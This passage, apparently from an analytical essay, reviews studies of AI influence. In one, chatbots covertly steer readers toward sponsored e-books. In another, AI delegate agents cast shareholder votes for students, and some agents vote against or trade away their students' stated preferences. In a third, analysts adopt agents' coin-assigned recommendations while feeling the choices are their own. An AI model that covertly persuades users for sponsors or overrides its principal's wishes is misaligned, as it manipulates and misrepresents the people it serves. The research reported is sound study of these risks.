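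That protection is weaker for taste, because people ask an assistant what to read or where to eat perhaps every day, and probably ask about economic policy much less often. The political chatbot also had to argue people out of a view they already held, whereas someone choosing a novel often has no firm preference between the options. And an assistant can influence taste without arguing, by choosing what to show. But people quickly find out whether they enjoy a film, while a mistaken opinion about economic policy may never inconvenience them. That quick feedback should limit how far an assistant can push someone towards things they dislike.

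*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested influence on a matter of taste by having 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

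| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot persuaded while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

Even hidden persuasion raised the share 18 points above the search engine's in a single session, and only 15% of readers in that group reported noticing any bias. Listing the books first made little difference. The order of the catalogue also made little difference in Matz and colleagues' second study.

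Before learning about the sponsorship, readers could swap their book for $1. Only about a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had steered them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among readers who had been steered, so most of those who had kept one still did. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as real conviction. It could equally mean that each reader would have liked many other books in the catalogue about as much, so steering did them little harm.

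Steering someone to one book hardly matters, but the same push repeated for years could determine much of what they read. Nobody has tested this. There is good evidence that a chatbot can redirect a single choice of book, but much weaker evidence that it can change what a person likes. A company whose assistant is funded by sponsors has an obvious reason to try, and *Guardian Angels* warns that chatbots serve their owners' interests, including advertising, before their users'.

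### Votes cast by an AI delegate

People may keep a steered book simply because they enjoy it. Votes are a cleaner test of whether people endorse what an AI chooses for them, because there is nothing to approve of except the choice. The question already matters in practice. The political scientist Andrew Hall reports in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* that an AI system is said to be replacing the human advisers who guide JPMorgan's shareholder votes for $7 trillion of clients' assets.

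*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes experiments with a class of 30 Stanford students. Each student first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what the votes were for. Each then explained their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the agent voted on the same proposals. The agents matched the students' votes 62% of the time on average.

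Two agents matched all ten votes. One belonged to a student who had noticed that the agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, and told it to ask ten questions she would find hard. The other belonged to a student who had told the agent to challenge his answers. Hall and colleagues calculate that two perfect scores would have a 1-in-4,600 chance if the agents were guessing at random. But if all 30 agents had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, the probability of at least two perfect scores would be about 3%. The methods look promising, but two students are too few to show that they work. The 62% is also hard to judge without knowing how often predicting the majority vote would have been right.

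In a later session, the agents could trade votes for tokens, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against every preference its student held and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. A third sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and used the tokens on the other two. That student said the trade reflected his real preferences better than anything else the agent did, although a test that only counts matching votes could score it as a mistake.

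Endorsement is not a reliable test either. Hall and colleagues report that students often didn't know what they thought about an issue. Sometimes the agent stated a principle that felt right to them, but at other times they seemed to be "letting Claude do the thinking". A student who adopts a principle only because it sounds plausible will also endorse the votes that follow from it.

An experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests this is a real danger. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that 50 professional analysts did a statistical task with AI agents. The task involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Those who initially favoured the other option switched in 60% of cases, compared with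 6% when the agent agreed with them. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others.

A coin toss had determined which option these analysts heard arguments for, yet half of them felt that the result was their own. However, the researchers had made the agents' leanings unusually strong, and choosing a statistical method is not a matter of taste. Researchers could test AI delegates in the same way, by showing some people the vote their delegate actually recommends and others the opposite vote, with equally good arguments for each. If people endorsed both about equally often, their approval would be little evidence that the delegate had understood them.
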